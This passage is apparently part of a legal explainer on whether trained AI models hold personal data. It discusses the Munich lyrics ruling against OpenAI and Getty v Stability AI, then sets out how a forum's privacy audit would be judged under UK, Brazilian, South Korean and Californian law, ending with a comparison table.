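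OpenAI appealed to the Munich Higher Regional Court, and the case's entry in the Gesetze Bayern database gives no decision date. England's High Court had reached a different result a week earlier in *Getty Images v Stability AI*. It held that an image generator's weights were not an "infringing copy" under British copyright law, because the model had never stored or reproduced the photographs. The judge later allowed Getty to appeal on this point.

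The two rulings conflict less than they seem. The Munich court had evidence that the model reproduced complete lyrics, while the English judge had found that the model contained no copies. Neither ruling decides what counts as personal data. But the Munich ruling weakens the argument in the Hamburg authority's 2024 paper that a model can't contain text because the text is split into tokens and probabilities.

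### Using the audit outside the EU

If the forum also has members in Britain, Brazil, South Korea and California, most of its measurements remain useful there, because a leak rate doesn't depend on the law. But the forum has to check each place's law to know what it must do about the result.

**United Kingdom.** The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 amended the UK's version of the GDPR but kept its definition of personal data and the duty to carry out a DPIA for high-risk processing. In its guidance on AI, the British regulator accepts that some models contain personal data, either by design or because an attacker can infer it. To judge whether data is anonymous, the regulator asks whether a "motivated intruder" could identify someone, meaning a competent and determined person who uses public sources but has no specialist skills and doesn't break the law. The forum's test with a web-searching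 AI agent reasonably approximates such an intruder.

The Act's largest change is a looser rule on automated decisions, but this would make little difference to the forum's flagging tool because stricter conditions still apply to special-category data.

**Brazil.** In July 2024, a few weeks after Meta's pause in the EU, Brazil's data protection authority, the ANPD, ordered the company to stop using Brazilian users' data to train generative AI, with a daily fine of 50,000 reais for disobeying. Its concerns included an inadequate legal basis, poor information for users, obstacles to objecting and the use of children's data. The ANPD lifted the order at the end of August after Meta agreed to notify users, simplify its objection form and exclude minors' data for the time being. Like the European cases, this one was based on notices and rights rather than tests of a model.

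Brazil's general data protection law treats anonymised data as personal if someone can reverse the anonymisation with reasonable effort, judged by factors such as cost and time. The forum could therefore reuse its record of what each attack cost.

**South Korea.** The Personal Information Protection Commission published guidance on generative AI in August 2025. It distinguishes between companies that rent a model, those that adapt an existing one, as the forum does, and those that train their own. The guidance recommends safeguards for the data, the model and the surrounding system, which the forum's audit similarly treats separately. Korean law also allows companies to use pseudonymised data for scientific research without consent. If the forum's project counts as research, this could let it train on masked posts, an option the GDPR doesn't offer in the same form.

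Since January 2025, California's privacy law has expressly stated that personal information can exist in "artificial intelligence systems that are capable of outputting personal information". An extraction test checks almost directly for this capability. A successful membership inference attack fits the wording less well, because it doesn't require the model to output personal information.

In other respects California's law is narrower than the GDPR. It generally excludes information that people have lawfully made available to the public, so it may not cover scraped posts that count as personal data in Europe. It also applies only to businesses that meet at least one threshold, such as having annual revenue above about $26.6 million or buying, selling or sharing the data of at least 100,000 consumers or households. A forum with 50,000 members might not meet any of them.

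If the law applies, the forum needs a risk assessment because it processes health information. The deadline is 31 December 2027 for processing that began before 2026 and continues. The rules on automated decisions cover areas such as employment, housing, lending and healthcare, and suspending a forum account doesn't clearly fall under any of these.

| | Can a model hold personal data? | Is an assessment mandatory? | What does the company owe people on automated decisions? |
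|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | Yes, according to the regulator's guidance | Yes, for high-risk processing | Information, a chance to comment and contest, and human review on request |
| Brazil | The law doesn't mention models, so the general definition applies | The authority can demand an impact report | Review on request, though not necessarily by a human, and information about the criteria |
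| South Korea | The law doesn't mention models, so the general definition applies | For certain public bodies; companies are encouraged to do one | An explanation on request, and a right to refuse decisions with a significant effect |
| California | Yes, if the system can output it | Yes, for covered businesses whose processing poses a significant risk | From January 2027, advance notice, an explanation and, with exceptions, an opt-out |

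The forum could keep one technical file for all these countries and add a short legal annex for each. The EU's anonymity test is a sensible basis for the technical part, because it considers the widest range of attackers. Meeting California's standard isn't enough to show that a model meets the EU's, because California's definition of de-identified data relies partly on a company's public promise not to re-identify anyone and on contracts that bind recipients. The EDPB's draft allows such contracts only to support technical measures.
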